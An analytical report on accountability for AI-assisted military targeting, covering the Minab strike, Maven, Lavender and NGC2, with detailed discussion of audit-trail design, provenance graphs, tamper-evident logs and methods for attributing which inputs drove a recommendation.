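Palantir has an interest in avoiding blame. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies. The addition shows that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

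In March, officials put less weight on AI, telling The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they thought was ordinary human error. This and what officials told Bloomberg in September can both be true, because the March statement is about where the wrong label came from and the September one is partly about why nobody caught it. The March officials were also speaking early in the investigation.

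Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If the targeting systems already contained warnings about old records, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to provide them. The warnings may have been in the source databases but not shown in Maven, or commanders may have seen warnings that the staff did not. There may also have been so many warnings that people stopped reading them. Investigators could distinguish these possibilities with a log of which screens each person opened, and each possibility would suggest that different people were responsible.

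Even less evidence exists about Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven used at the time. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither connects Claude to the school.

#### Who has answered for it

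By mid-October 2026, no one had been publicly held responsible for the strike. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, which quotes an official as saying the delay since then reflected failures going back years. Other officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. None of these accounts mentions disciplinary action.

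The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon kept describing the investigation as unfinished, and the report might not become public even after the committee received it.

The only official body to publish a finding is a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. It also said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding, though it could support later cases in international courts. Whether the failure went beyond negligence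 depends on what people knew or ignored, and the best evidence of that is in the American records.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Outsiders have testimony but no logs for the Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described them in two *+972 Magazine* articles, "A mass assassination factory" (2023) and "Lavender" (2024). The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, by his account, rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

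Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously to Abraham about Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They also said the army adopted it widely after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

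The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It has described the Gospel as a tool that helps analysts produce targets, and said that a person makes the final identification.

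Both sides describe software that organises intelligence on suspects and a person who acts on it, but they disagree about how much that person checked. The six officers had direct experience of the system, which is better evidence than outsiders usually get, but they may not represent every unit or every month of the war. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of checks lasting seconds. The military's reply describes what its rules require, which soldiers under pressure don't always follow.

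The 90% figure is also hard to use. It appears to measure how often analysts agreed with Lavender about a person's membership, and the analysts could have been wrong too. It doesn't give the error rate among people the army attacked, which would depend on how many names officers rejected and whether those people had been misidentified.

Investigators could resolve much of this for any one strike if they knew when an officer opened and approved the file, especially if they also had a record of what the software displayed. The Israeli military has not published such records, and it is unclear whether its systems kept them.

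## What an audit trail has to record

After most of these attacks, investigators could find out what the equipment had detected, or what people later remembered, but rarely what was on the screen when someone decided to strike. An audit trail for a targeting system has to fill that gap. Its contents follow from the questions a reviewer would ask:

| Question | What the system needs to save | What goes wrong without it |
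|---|---|---|
| What did each sensor report, and when? | The original reading or image and the time the sensor took it | Nobody can tell a sensor fault from a fusion fault |
| How did software merge the reports? | The inputs to each match and estimate, the match scores, the rejected matches | Two vehicles in one track look like one vehicle |
| Which software produced the output? | Exact versions of programs and models, plus thresholds, weights, filters and priors | Rerunning the data may give a different answer |
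| What did the operator see? | A screen recording, or the data and interface version needed to redraw the screen | A warning behind an unopened tab looks like a warning the operator ignored |
| What did the operator not see? | Options that software filtered out or ranked lower | The choice looks more obvious than it was |
| Who acted? | The person or service, and the authority they were using | An automated change looks like a human one |
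| What did people know at that moment? | The time each report reached the operator's node, with later corrections as separate entries | Reviewers judge the decision by information that came afterwards |

The software in use can change within days. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*, Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian calls NGC2 a system that "will never be finished, by design", because it has to keep up with new technology. An entry that reads "NGC2, July 2026" would therefore be almost useless. The unit needs to keep a copy of each model it used, along with the settings, such as the weights used to rank aircraft. Storing the models takes little space, since a 500-megabyte classifier replaced every week adds up to 26 gigabytes a year.

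*Anduril LatticeOS* argues that the missing records are those of the machine-learning models that run on Lattice, and that the network carrying their messages is not the problem. Its author has no inside knowledge of Lattice, but the argument about the models is sound. A network can record that a classifier published "hostile", but it can record the classifier's score or version only if the classifier sends them. The paper goes too far in ruling out the network as a problem, because only the network's own records can show when a message arrived or which headquarters passed it on.

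### A provenance graph for one vehicle

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard for describing where data came from. PROV has three basic parts. An *entity* is a thing, such as an image or a label. An *activity*, such as a run of a classifier, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or entity. Because Lattice already uses "entity" for its record of an object, this section calls PROV's entities *items* for clarity.

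Take the earlier vehicle, which was 80% likely to be hostile if its two feeds were independent but 40% likely if both repeated one source. In an invented system, the record might look like this:

| Label | Type | Content | Made from or used | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I7 | Item | Drone image, taken at 09:12:00 | – | Drone unit |
| K | Activity | Classifier run at 09:12:04, model 3.2, threshold 0.6 | Used I7 | Drone unit's software |
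| L1 | Item | "Hostile", six to one (feed A) | Made by K | Drone unit's software |
| R | Activity | Reformatting and relay at 09:12:30 | Used L1 | Partner headquarters |
| L2 | Item | "Hostile", six to one (feed B) | Made by R | Partner headquarters |
| F | Activity | Fusion run at 09:12:41, version 5.1, prior 10% | Used L1 and L2 | Command post's software |
| A | Item | "Hostile, 80%, two sources" | Made by F | Command post's software |
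| D | Activity | Confirmation of the label at 09:13:40 | Used A | Analyst |

Drawn as a graph, with time running from left to right:

```
I7 --> K --> L1 ------------------> F --> A --> D
              \                    /
               `--> R --> L2 -----'
```

A reviewer works backwards from A. The fusion run used L1 and L2, which have different names and came from different organisations. But L2 came from the relay R, which used L1, so both feeds trace back to one label and one image.

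A program can find this without anyone looking at the picture. It lists each feed's ancestors, including the feed itself, and checks for overlap. Feed A's list is L1, K and I7, and feed B's is L2, R, L1, K and I7. Everything in feed B came from L1, so the program should count the evidence once, which gives 40%.

If the partner headquarters had run its own classifier on the drone's image, the two lists would share only I7. The graph would then show that the feeds overlap, but not how much their errors do. If both classifiers had been trained on the same pictures, the graph would show this only if someone had entered the training data as an item too. Designers have to leave some things out because a very detailed graph is slow to search, but the training set seems worth including because it changes rarely and can cause errors in every classifier trained on it.

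All of this depends on the relay preserving L1's identifier. If the partner's software had dropped it when reformatting the report, feed B's history would have ended at the partner headquarters, and the graph would have shown two independent sources. A reviewer might still have suspected that the reports shared a source, because they matched exactly and arrived 26 seconds apart, but would have had to go to the partner to prove it.

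The graph also helps in judging the analyst fairly. Her screen showed "two sources", and she had no way of knowing that this was wrong. The people who connected the relay and those who designed the fusion software to trust it need to explain the error. They could have prevented it by running the same ancestor check before the software displayed 80%.

### What the analyst knew at the time

Suppose that at 09:20 the partner headquarters announces that feed B was a copy. The software recalculates and displays 40%. If it overwrites the earlier figure, it will later look to a reviewer as if an analyst confirmed a hostile label on a 40% chance, and the reviewer may conclude that she was reckless.

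The audit trail therefore has to keep the old value and record three timestamps for each item: when the sensor made the observation, when the item reached the analyst's node, and when the screen displayed it. The reviewer can then retrieve everything that had reached the analyst's node by 09:13:40 and exclude what came later. Live databases are usually built to show current values. Anduril explains that Lattice's shared record, for instance, keeps only the latest override source for each field. A full history would therefore have to come from a separate log.

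### Protecting the log from changes

In an *append-only* log, software can add entries but can't change or delete them. A correction is a new entry that points to the old one. An administrator who controls the computer may be able to bypass this restriction, so designers add *hash chaining*, which makes changes detectable.

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Each entry's fingerprint depends on its own content and on the fingerprint before it:

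hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the record, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new record's value and keeps the last two digits. The chain below starts from a fingerprint of 10.

| Record | Value | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 80 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed chance of "hostile", in % | 80 | 50 | 10 |
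| Seconds the analyst had the file open | 12 | 62 | 82 |
| Confirmed (1) or rejected (0) | 1 | 35 | 75 |

Changing the first record changes every fingerprint after it. A two-digit fingerprint is easy to match by trial and error, but real functions such as SHA-256 produce 256 binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint.

A dishonest administrator could still alter a record and recalculate the whole chain. The system can expose this by sending its latest fingerprint every minute to an organisation the administrator doesn't control, such as an inspector general's office. If the office holds "35" and the log now ends in "75", someone has changed it. Entries made since the last transmission remain open to tampering for up to a minute, or longer if the link is down.

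Hash chaining can't detect entries that were false when the software wrote them or events that the system never logged. Unlogged events are probably the more common problem.

### Clocks and lost connections

The order of two events can decide who was at fault. Suppose the partner's correction had reached the command post at 09:13:39 by the server's clock, and the analyst had confirmed the label at 09:13:40 by her tablet's clock. If each clock could be off by up to two seconds, these times don't establish which event came first. They would have to be more than four seconds apart to do so.

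Regularly logging how far each clock differs from satellite time reduces the doubt about which event came first, but this stops working if an enemy jams the satellite signal. A more reliable method is for the tablet to store, with her confirmation, a fingerprint of the latest data it had received. If that data doesn't include the correction, the tablet hadn't received it when she confirmed, whatever either clock showed.

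A node that loses its connection has to keep its own chain of records and share it later. It is safer to keep the chains separate and record the points at which the nodes exchanged messages than to merge them into one timeline, which hides uncertainty about the order of events. If the enemy destroys a node before it reconnects, its records since the last exchange are lost.

Lost connections are a practical concern for NGC2. At the July exercise in the Mojave Desert, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Others kept maps on whiteboards as backups while they learned to use their tablets. The backups were sensible, but a decision made from a whiteboard is not recorded in any log. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) notes that after a test in early 2026, Army evaluators wanted future events to examine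 how the data layer and the cloud interact when communications are poor. Those events would be a good opportunity to check whether audit records survive poor communications as well as the tracks do.

Frontline units may also get parts of the system later than headquarters. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that it was easier to provide data and applications at higher levels than to get radios and computing devices to smaller units. For a while, the best records may therefore be at headquarters, furthest from the sensors.

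### Storage and retention

Saving everything is affordable at a headquarters but harder in a vehicle. Assume a command post receives 20 drone videos at 5 megabits per second, records 20 operators' screens at 1 megabit per second, and logs one-kilobyte updates for 500 tracks every second:

| Data | Per day |
|---|---|
| Drone video | 1,080 GB |
| Screen recordings | 216 GB |
| Track updates | 43 GB |
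| Total | about 1,340 GB |

Thirty days of data would take about 40 terabytes. A vehicle recording the same data to a 2-terabyte drive would run out of space in a day and a half. If it kept only one camera's video and one operator's screen, the drive would last about a month. Track updates take by far the least space, so even a unit that has to delete its video could keep a complete history of labels and positions.

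An audit trail should keep the history of a target database entry for at least as long as anyone can use the entry, plus the period in which someone could investigate a strike based on it. Allegations often arrive late, and the evidence may be much older than the strike. In the Minab case, an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, seven years before the missiles hit. A rule that kept routine data for 30 days and strike-related data for years would miss that record if the longer period started on the day of the attack.

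Units also have a reason to keep recommendations that people rejected, which a retention rule based on strikes would delete first. Without these records, nobody can tell whether an analyst who approved a bad target was usually careful, or how often the software was wrong.

### Records at different levels of secrecy

The source of a report is often more secret than the report. A soldier may be cleared to know that a vehicle is probably hostile but not that the information came from a tapped phone. If the provenance graph replaces the source with "withheld", two feeds could both rely on that phone and nobody at the soldier's clearance level would find out.

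An audit trail can identify each secret source by a meaningless code that stays the same wherever the source appears. If feeds A and B both carry the code "X41", software can detect that they share a source without revealing what it is. The agencies need to share a method of assigning codes, because otherwise they would give the same source different codes. The codes also leak a little information, since someone who sees X41 only in reports about one building may guess what it refers to.

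A reviewer eventually needs someone who knows which sources the codes stand for. A small cleared team could do this by answering narrow questions, such as whether two sources were the same. The log must also record who reads it, because a complete account of how a force finds its targets would be very valuable to an enemy.

### What a log cannot prove

The log in the example would show that the analyst had the file open for 12 seconds. She may have studied the image for all 12 or spent 10 of them answering a colleague's question. Eye-tracking equipment could show where she looked, but people can look at a warning without taking it in.

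Intent is even harder to establish. An officer who approves a strike despite a flag on an old database entry may not have noticed the flag, may have thought it was wrong, or may have seen the risk and accepted it. All three produce the same click but could lead to very different legal results. The Vincennes tape, similarly, did not show why the crew held their mistaken belief. Recording conversations would help. So would asking the officer to type a reason when approving a flagged target, although people who have to do this often will soon start pasting in the same sentence.

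Even the identity of the person can be uncertain, because a log records the account in use and not who is holding the device. Axios reports that soldiers testing NGC2 had to enter long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders pushed suppliers to let them log in once. That was probably the right decision for people under fire. But if a sergeant logs in and hands the tablet to a private, the private's actions may appear under the sergeant's name. Requiring a short code for the most important actions, such as changing a label to "hostile", would reduce the problem without bringing back the long passwords.

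A log can also change the behaviour it records. If analysts know that reviewers will check how long each file was open, some will leave files open longer without reading them.

### The Army's 2025 memo on NGC2

For a time, an early version of NGC2, the Army's new command network, did not record its users' actions. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that "we cannot see what users are doing". According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report republished by BNN Bloomberg, any authorised user could open all the applications and data regardless of clearance or need, and no logs tracked what they did. Collins (2025) reported in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that Chiulli also criticised what looked to him like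 a rush to add capabilities "without actual oversight".

Chiulli was describing very early software, seven weeks after the Army awarded the contract. Individual applications may have kept some records. But someone investigating a misused file or a mistaken label might have had no reliable way to tell who was responsible.

Anduril replied that the concerns had already been addressed in the normal course of development and that the memo was an "outdated snapshot". Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. A later version of the Reuters report, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), quoted Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor. Garciga said that many issues had been fixed within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

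These replies are plausible, since turning on logging can be quick. But they deal mostly with whether outsiders could break into the software. Anduril's statement is broad enough to cover user logging, yet neither the company nor Garciga specified when logging began, which actions it covered or how long the Army would keep the records. Palantir's reply didn't address logging. The claim in Collins's headline that the Army resolved the risks immediately is based on the Army's own statement.

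Reporting from 2026 doesn't establish whether NGC2 records what users do. GAO examined the programme's schedule and costs in August and mentioned neither the memo nor user logging. It did report that the Army's requirements for the data layer include services that could help manage security and access, which is a sign of intent. Army officials told Axios that monitoring tools had detected unusual behaviour by one application during a test and isolated it automatically. The Army can therefore now see some of what its applications do, but the officials did not discuss user logging.

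In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper, which scans commercial suppliers' code before the Army adopts it. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* quotes the acting chief information officer, Gabe Chiulli, who appears to have written the memo. If so, the official who warned about the problem now has more power to act on it. However, Gatekeeper covers the security of the software and not the record of its users. The Army and Anduril have probably fixed the worst of the logging problem, but nobody independent has publicly confirmed it.

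### Whether one system keeps better records than nine

Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems and NGC2 is replacing others, which should improve the audit trail. With nine systems, a target passes through eight handovers, and someone has to preserve the link between records at each one. If the link has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, only 66% of targets have an unbroken trail. An integrated system can carry one identifier from the first detection to the strike, and one log-in can identify the user throughout.

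Even when an operator works from one integrated screen, the records behind it may be kept separately. Axios counts more than 40 applications in NGC2, and GAO reports that a different Army programme manager is responsible for each of its four layers. An investigator might find the operator's actions in an application, the track history in the data layer, and the arrival times in the infrastructure or transport layer. In that case the old handovers would still exist, but the operator couldn't see them.

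Separate systems can make errors easier to trace. When staff copied a target from one system to another, each kept its own version, and a mismatch could reveal when an error entered. In an integrated system, one wrong value may appear everywhere at once and look as if it had always been there. A logging failure also affects the whole system, as the 2025 prototype showed.

In the release that declared NGC2 ready to scale, the U.S. Army promotes unified data as a way to make decisions faster and attack more targets in less time. The release doesn't claim that NGC2 keeps better records than the older systems, and no public study compares the two sets of records. Integration makes a good audit trail easier to build, but there is too little evidence so far to tell whether the Army has built one.

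### Official requirements and whether anyone tests them

Directive 3000.09 requires the data sources of weapons with autonomous functions to be auditable, but it probably doesn't cover Maven. A broader Pentagon instruction, 8510.01, requires the department's systems to follow Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) found that the instruction allows no exceptions for particular systems. The instruction should therefore apply to Maven and NGC2.

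The catalogue's audit controls cover much of the engineering described above. Some call for records that show what happened, when and where, with what result, and which people or programs were involved. Others deal with clocks, storage space, protection against tampering, and retention. Another covers recording a user's session, which is close to a screen recording.

NIST wrote its catalogue of controls for security and privacy, and each organisation decides which events its systems log. A targeting system could comply by recording that an analyst opened a file at 09:13:28 and changed a label at 09:13:40. The controls don't specifically require it to save the 10% prior, the fact that feed B came from feed A, or the aircraft that ranked second. A programme could choose to log these, but an inspector who checked only for compliance might never notice they were missing.

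The inspector general's audit is the best public evidence of how well the Pentagon follows these rules in a large data system. It covered Advana, a repository that collects data from 437 other systems for purposes such as logistics and readiness. Advana isn't a targeting system, but it belongs to the office of the chief digital and AI officer and also has to combine many sources.

Auditors tested 20 controls and rated five as not effective, including those for checking incoming data, handling errors, and handling and retaining information. The office had no data-sharing agreement for 78 of the 387 non-financial systems that supplied Advana. Of 29 people with special privileges to change Advana's settings or affect how it processed data, 26 had access forms that didn't properly support their access. Some of them may have needed it, but such accounts matter for any audit trail because their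 holders are often best placed to alter the trail.

Officials in the office said they had not thought the controls were required for a system as large and complicated as Advana. This answer is worrying because reviewers most need help with large and complicated systems. The auditors also recommended a banner to warn users that the data might be inaccurate or incomplete. The Pentagon official who replied for the office disagreed, though he acknowledged that many of the source systems contained such data. He argued that quality was the responsibility of the people who supplied and used the data. Ten of the auditors' 12 recommendations were unresolved when the report came out in May 2026.

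The auditors tested only whether the office had a policy and procedures for audit trails, and found that it did. They did not test whether Advana's logs contained what the policy required, because they were auditing the connections between systems. No comparable public audit covers the logs of Maven or Lattice.

The Army could run a more direct test at its next large exercise. An outside team would pick 20 simulated strikes at random, including some on the wrong object, and try to reconstruct each from the logs alone. The organisers could check the reconstructions, because they would know what each object was and could film the operators' screens. If the team couldn't establish which feeds led to a "hostile" label, or who confirmed it, the Army would have found a gap in its logs without anyone being killed.

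## Working out which inputs drove a recommendation

When investigators ask what a recommendation was based on, they may mean which inputs the software had, which of them changed its output, or which of them the person deciding relied on. The answers can differ. The combat system on the USS Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude, but the captain fired believing the plane was much lower.

A provenance record shows which inputs the software had, and input attribution is used to work out which of them changed its output. Attribution can't establish what an officer relied on, because nobody can rerun her decision with one report removed. To find that out, an investigator needs anything the officer wrote down before she saw the software's recommendation, a recording of her screen, and her own account, which may have changed since the decision.

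### Reading the weights from a formula

Attribution is easiest when software combines its inputs with an explicit formula. For the vehicle whose position came from a radar and a more precise camera, the formula gave the camera 80% of the weight and the radar 20%. An investigator with the formula and the two sensors' variances can calculate these weights without running the software.

The odds formula for identity works in a similar way once the factors become logarithms, because multiplication then turns into addition:

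ln O = ln O₀ + ln L₁ + ln L₂

For the earlier vehicle with two independent feeds, the sum is −2.20 + 1.79 + 1.79 = 1.39 after rounding, or a probability of 80%. The first term is the 10% prior, and the two feeds contribute equally.

These weights explain the 80% figure, but they don't show whether the software would still have recommended an attack without one of the feeds, because that depends on the threshold it used.

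### Replaying the event with one input removed

A replay runs the same software on the saved data, leaves out one input and checks whether the recommendation changes. Suppose the software recommends an attack whenever the probability exceeds a threshold, and a reviewer tries every combination of the two feeds:

| Feeds used | Chance of "hostile" | Recommended above 35%? | Recommended above 50%? |
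|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | No | No |
| A only | 40% | Yes | No |
| B only | 40% | Yes | No |
| Both | 80% | Yes | Yes |

A feed scores one if removing it cancels the recommendation and zero if it doesn't. With a 35% threshold, both feeds score zero, because either one alone is enough for the recommendation. Removing both would cancel it, so the zeros don't mean that neither feed mattered. With a 50% threshold, removing either feed cancels the recommendation, so both score one.

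Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid the misleading zeros by dividing the credit. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) treats each type of input as a player in a game and gives the standard formula:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

φⱼ is the credit for feed j, and p is the number of feeds. The sum covers every group S that leaves out feed j, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of feeds in the group. The term v(S) is the software's output when it has only the feeds in S, which in this example is one for a recommendation and zero for none. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

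The reviewer adds the feeds one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much feed j changes the output when it joins. Two feeds can be added in only two orders. With the 35% threshold, feed A adds 1 to the output if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. With the 50% threshold, the reverse is true. The average is one half in both cases.

Feed B gets the same credit, so the Shapley values are identical at both thresholds, although removing a feed has opposite effects. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They studied methods, including the widely used SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline and which treat inputs separately when the model does. For reasonably complex models, these scores alone can be no better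 than random guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in one input. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out.

Another measure distinguishes the two thresholds without giving either feed a zero. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one supporter's vote is decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

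| Threshold | Removal score | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

"Responsibility" here is a property of causes and says nothing about guilt, because the definition ignores intentions and the alternatives a person had.

### What an investigator should ask for

The four rows of probabilities tell an investigator more than any of these scores, since all the scores follow from them. A useful request would therefore cover:

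- the software's output for every combination of feeds, or at least with each feed removed and with plausible pairs removed
- the threshold and prior in force at the time, and the output under reasonable alternatives
- what the software put in place of a removed feed
- which feeds share a source
- a run with nothing removed, to confirm that the replay reproduces the original output

The second item matters because the result depends on the settings as well as the feeds. With a prior of 1%, for example, the software would recommend nothing at either threshold, even with both feeds.

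Running every combination quickly becomes impractical, because each added feed doubles the number of runs. At a tenth of a second per run, ten feeds take under two minutes and 20 feeds take about 29 hours. With more feeds, reviewers have to group them or try a random sample of combinations.

### What counts as a missing input

To remove a feed, someone has to decide what takes its place. Leaving feed B out of the odds formula is like switching it off. Another option is to assume that B was working and reported nothing hostile, which would be evidence that the vehicle was harmless.

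If each feed flags 60% of hostile vehicles and 10% of others, as before, it fails to flag 40% of hostile vehicles and 90% of others. The absence of a flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If A flags a vehicle and B does not, the probability that it is hostile is 23%, compared with 40% if B is switched off.

With the 35% threshold, the system would therefore still make the recommendation if B were switched off, but not if B were silent. Both tests are valid. Switching B off shows what would have happened if B had broken down. Treating B as silent shows what would have happened if B had observed the vehicle and not flagged it, which is what an investigator needs to know if they suspect that B raised a false alarm.

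Neural networks make this choice harder because they need some input in every position. An all-black picture in place of the camera's image may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's output may be meaningless. Networks trained with one sensor hidden at random are less prone to this problem.

Replacing a value with one taken from other real examples can also create impossible cases. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian 45 m from a car with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. To measure the effect of the number of laser returns, standard SHAP may substitute the count from a truck near the car, which can be in the hundreds, more than any pedestrian at 45 m could produce. The paper's version of SHAP draws replacements only from objects in the same distance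 band.

### Feeds that share a source

Removing feeds one at a time can miss a decisive source that they share. In the earlier provenance example, both feeds came from one drone image, which the software counted twice. With the 35% threshold, removing either feed leaves the other copy in place, so the recommendation stands and both feeds score zero. Removing the image takes out both feeds, lowers the probability to 10% and cancels the recommendation.

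Shapley values can understate the importance of an image that arrives through several feeds, because they divide the credit among the feeds. If five feeds repeated the same image and any one was enough for a recommendation, each would get one fifth of the credit, and the image could look like five minor inputs. The reviewer should first use the provenance record to find the original sources, and then remove those to see whether the recommendation changes.

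### Heat maps for image classifiers

Explaining an image classifier's label usually means working out which part of the picture produced it. *Saliency methods* do this with a heat map. The simplest calculates the gradient, which is how much the classifier's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. This takes one backward pass through the network, which requires a similar amount of computation to the original classification.

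Gradients can miss important pixels when the classifier is already very confident, because small changes then barely move the score. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient over a series of images between a baseline, often all black, and the real image. This reduces the problem but makes the result depend on the baseline, and Bilodeau's proof applies to this method too.

Researchers often test a heat map by replacing the areas it highlights with some filler and measuring how far the model's score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared heat-map methods on a model that reads breast scans, and found that their ranking changed with the filler. Two methods performed about equally well even though their maps differed noticeably on scans with no lesion. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that such tests favour methods that use the same filler internally, and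 that it is unclear whether the method that does best on them helps people most.

A direct experiment is often more informative, as work on radar images of military vehicles shows. For several years, classifiers have identified vehicles with nearly 99% accuracy on MSTAR, a standard collection of such images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when earlier researchers swapped the background in the test images, and it reproduces the effect with a modern network.

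*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) measured the average brightness of the background in the training images as 0.215 for the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, and 0.084 for the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft gun. A network could therefore partly tell the two vehicles apart by the ground they stood on. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) used Shapley values for two regions, vehicle and background, and estimated that the background provided about 56% of the contribution in one network, though it calls this a rough estimate.

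An investigator could run the same experiment on a mistaken strike by placing the vehicle on different ground and classifying it again. If the label changed from "launcher" to "truck", the original classification depended on the surroundings.

### Tests on networks that combine sensors

When a neural network fuses several sensors, no formula shows how much weight the camera gets. In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) tested ways to estimate that weight in networks that detect vehicles in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They replaced the radar data with an unrelated sample and checked whether the camera's estimated share of the output stayed the same.

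With SHAP, the camera's share before and after the swap had a correlation of 0.69, where 1.00 is a perfect match. Park's own method scored 1.00. It records how the network's internal switches were set for the original data, freezes them, and runs each sensor's data through separately. This takes two passes through the network, while computing exact Shapley values requires one for every combination of sensors.

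The perfect score largely follows from the design, because radar data can't affect the camera's share once the switches are frozen. SHAP's lower score isn't necessarily a fault, because a camera's contribution may really depend on the radar, just as feed A's depends on feed B when the threshold is 50%. Park's method also leaves a remainder that isn't attributed to any sensor, and it can't fully divide the output of attention layers, which are common and mix information from different sensors.

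Cao and colleagues ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same recordings and noted which found each of 187,544 objects. This let them avoid examining the fusion network itself, whose weights they call "neither characterized nor auditable". Both detectors found 38% of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22%, only the camera detector found 9%, and neither found 31%. The camera detector alone found 17% of traffic cones but 3% of trucks.

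A reviewer could copy this method by running a separate detector on each sensor's saved data. If only the camera's detector found a vehicle, the camera probably mattered. But this only shows which sensors could have supported the detection. The fused network may have used them differently.

Another mistake is to judge an input's role in a recommendation by training a new network without it. *Efficient Multimodal Beam Prediction for Real-World 6G UAV Communications via Image-Position-Synthetic Fusion* (2026), a study of radio links to drones, used both this kind of retraining and Shapley values calculated for the full network, and points out that the two analyses answer different questions. Retraining can help a buyer decide whether a sensor is worth having, but an investigator needs to know how the network in use treated it. The study also found that degrading the camera images reduced their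 share of the credit and increased the other input's share. Shares measured on a clear test day may therefore be wrong for a strike in dust or fog.

These experiments used civilian systems, and no comparable public test covers Lattice or Maven.

### When a replay gives a different answer

A replay is useful only if it runs the same model; otherwise it shows how a different model processes the same reports. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may change a language model without changing its name, and notes that OpenAI offers a fingerprint code to help users detect such changes. Because the Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven, someone reviewing a brief that Claude wrote in February 2026 would need access to an archived copy of the model.

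Even the same language model may answer differently each time. These models normally pick each piece of text partly at random. Setting a value called the temperature to zero removes that randomness, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why answers can still differ. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order slightly affects the result. If two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of processors also affect the output, so the log should record the hardware.

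Engineers can make a model give the same answer each time it receives the same input, but this slows the server. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers on standard software and a single answer on software that calculates the same way for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version of such software cut server throughput by about 61.5%. It also describes a newer design that applies the slower process only to requests that need it. A military unit could use that design to run only targeting requests through the slower process.

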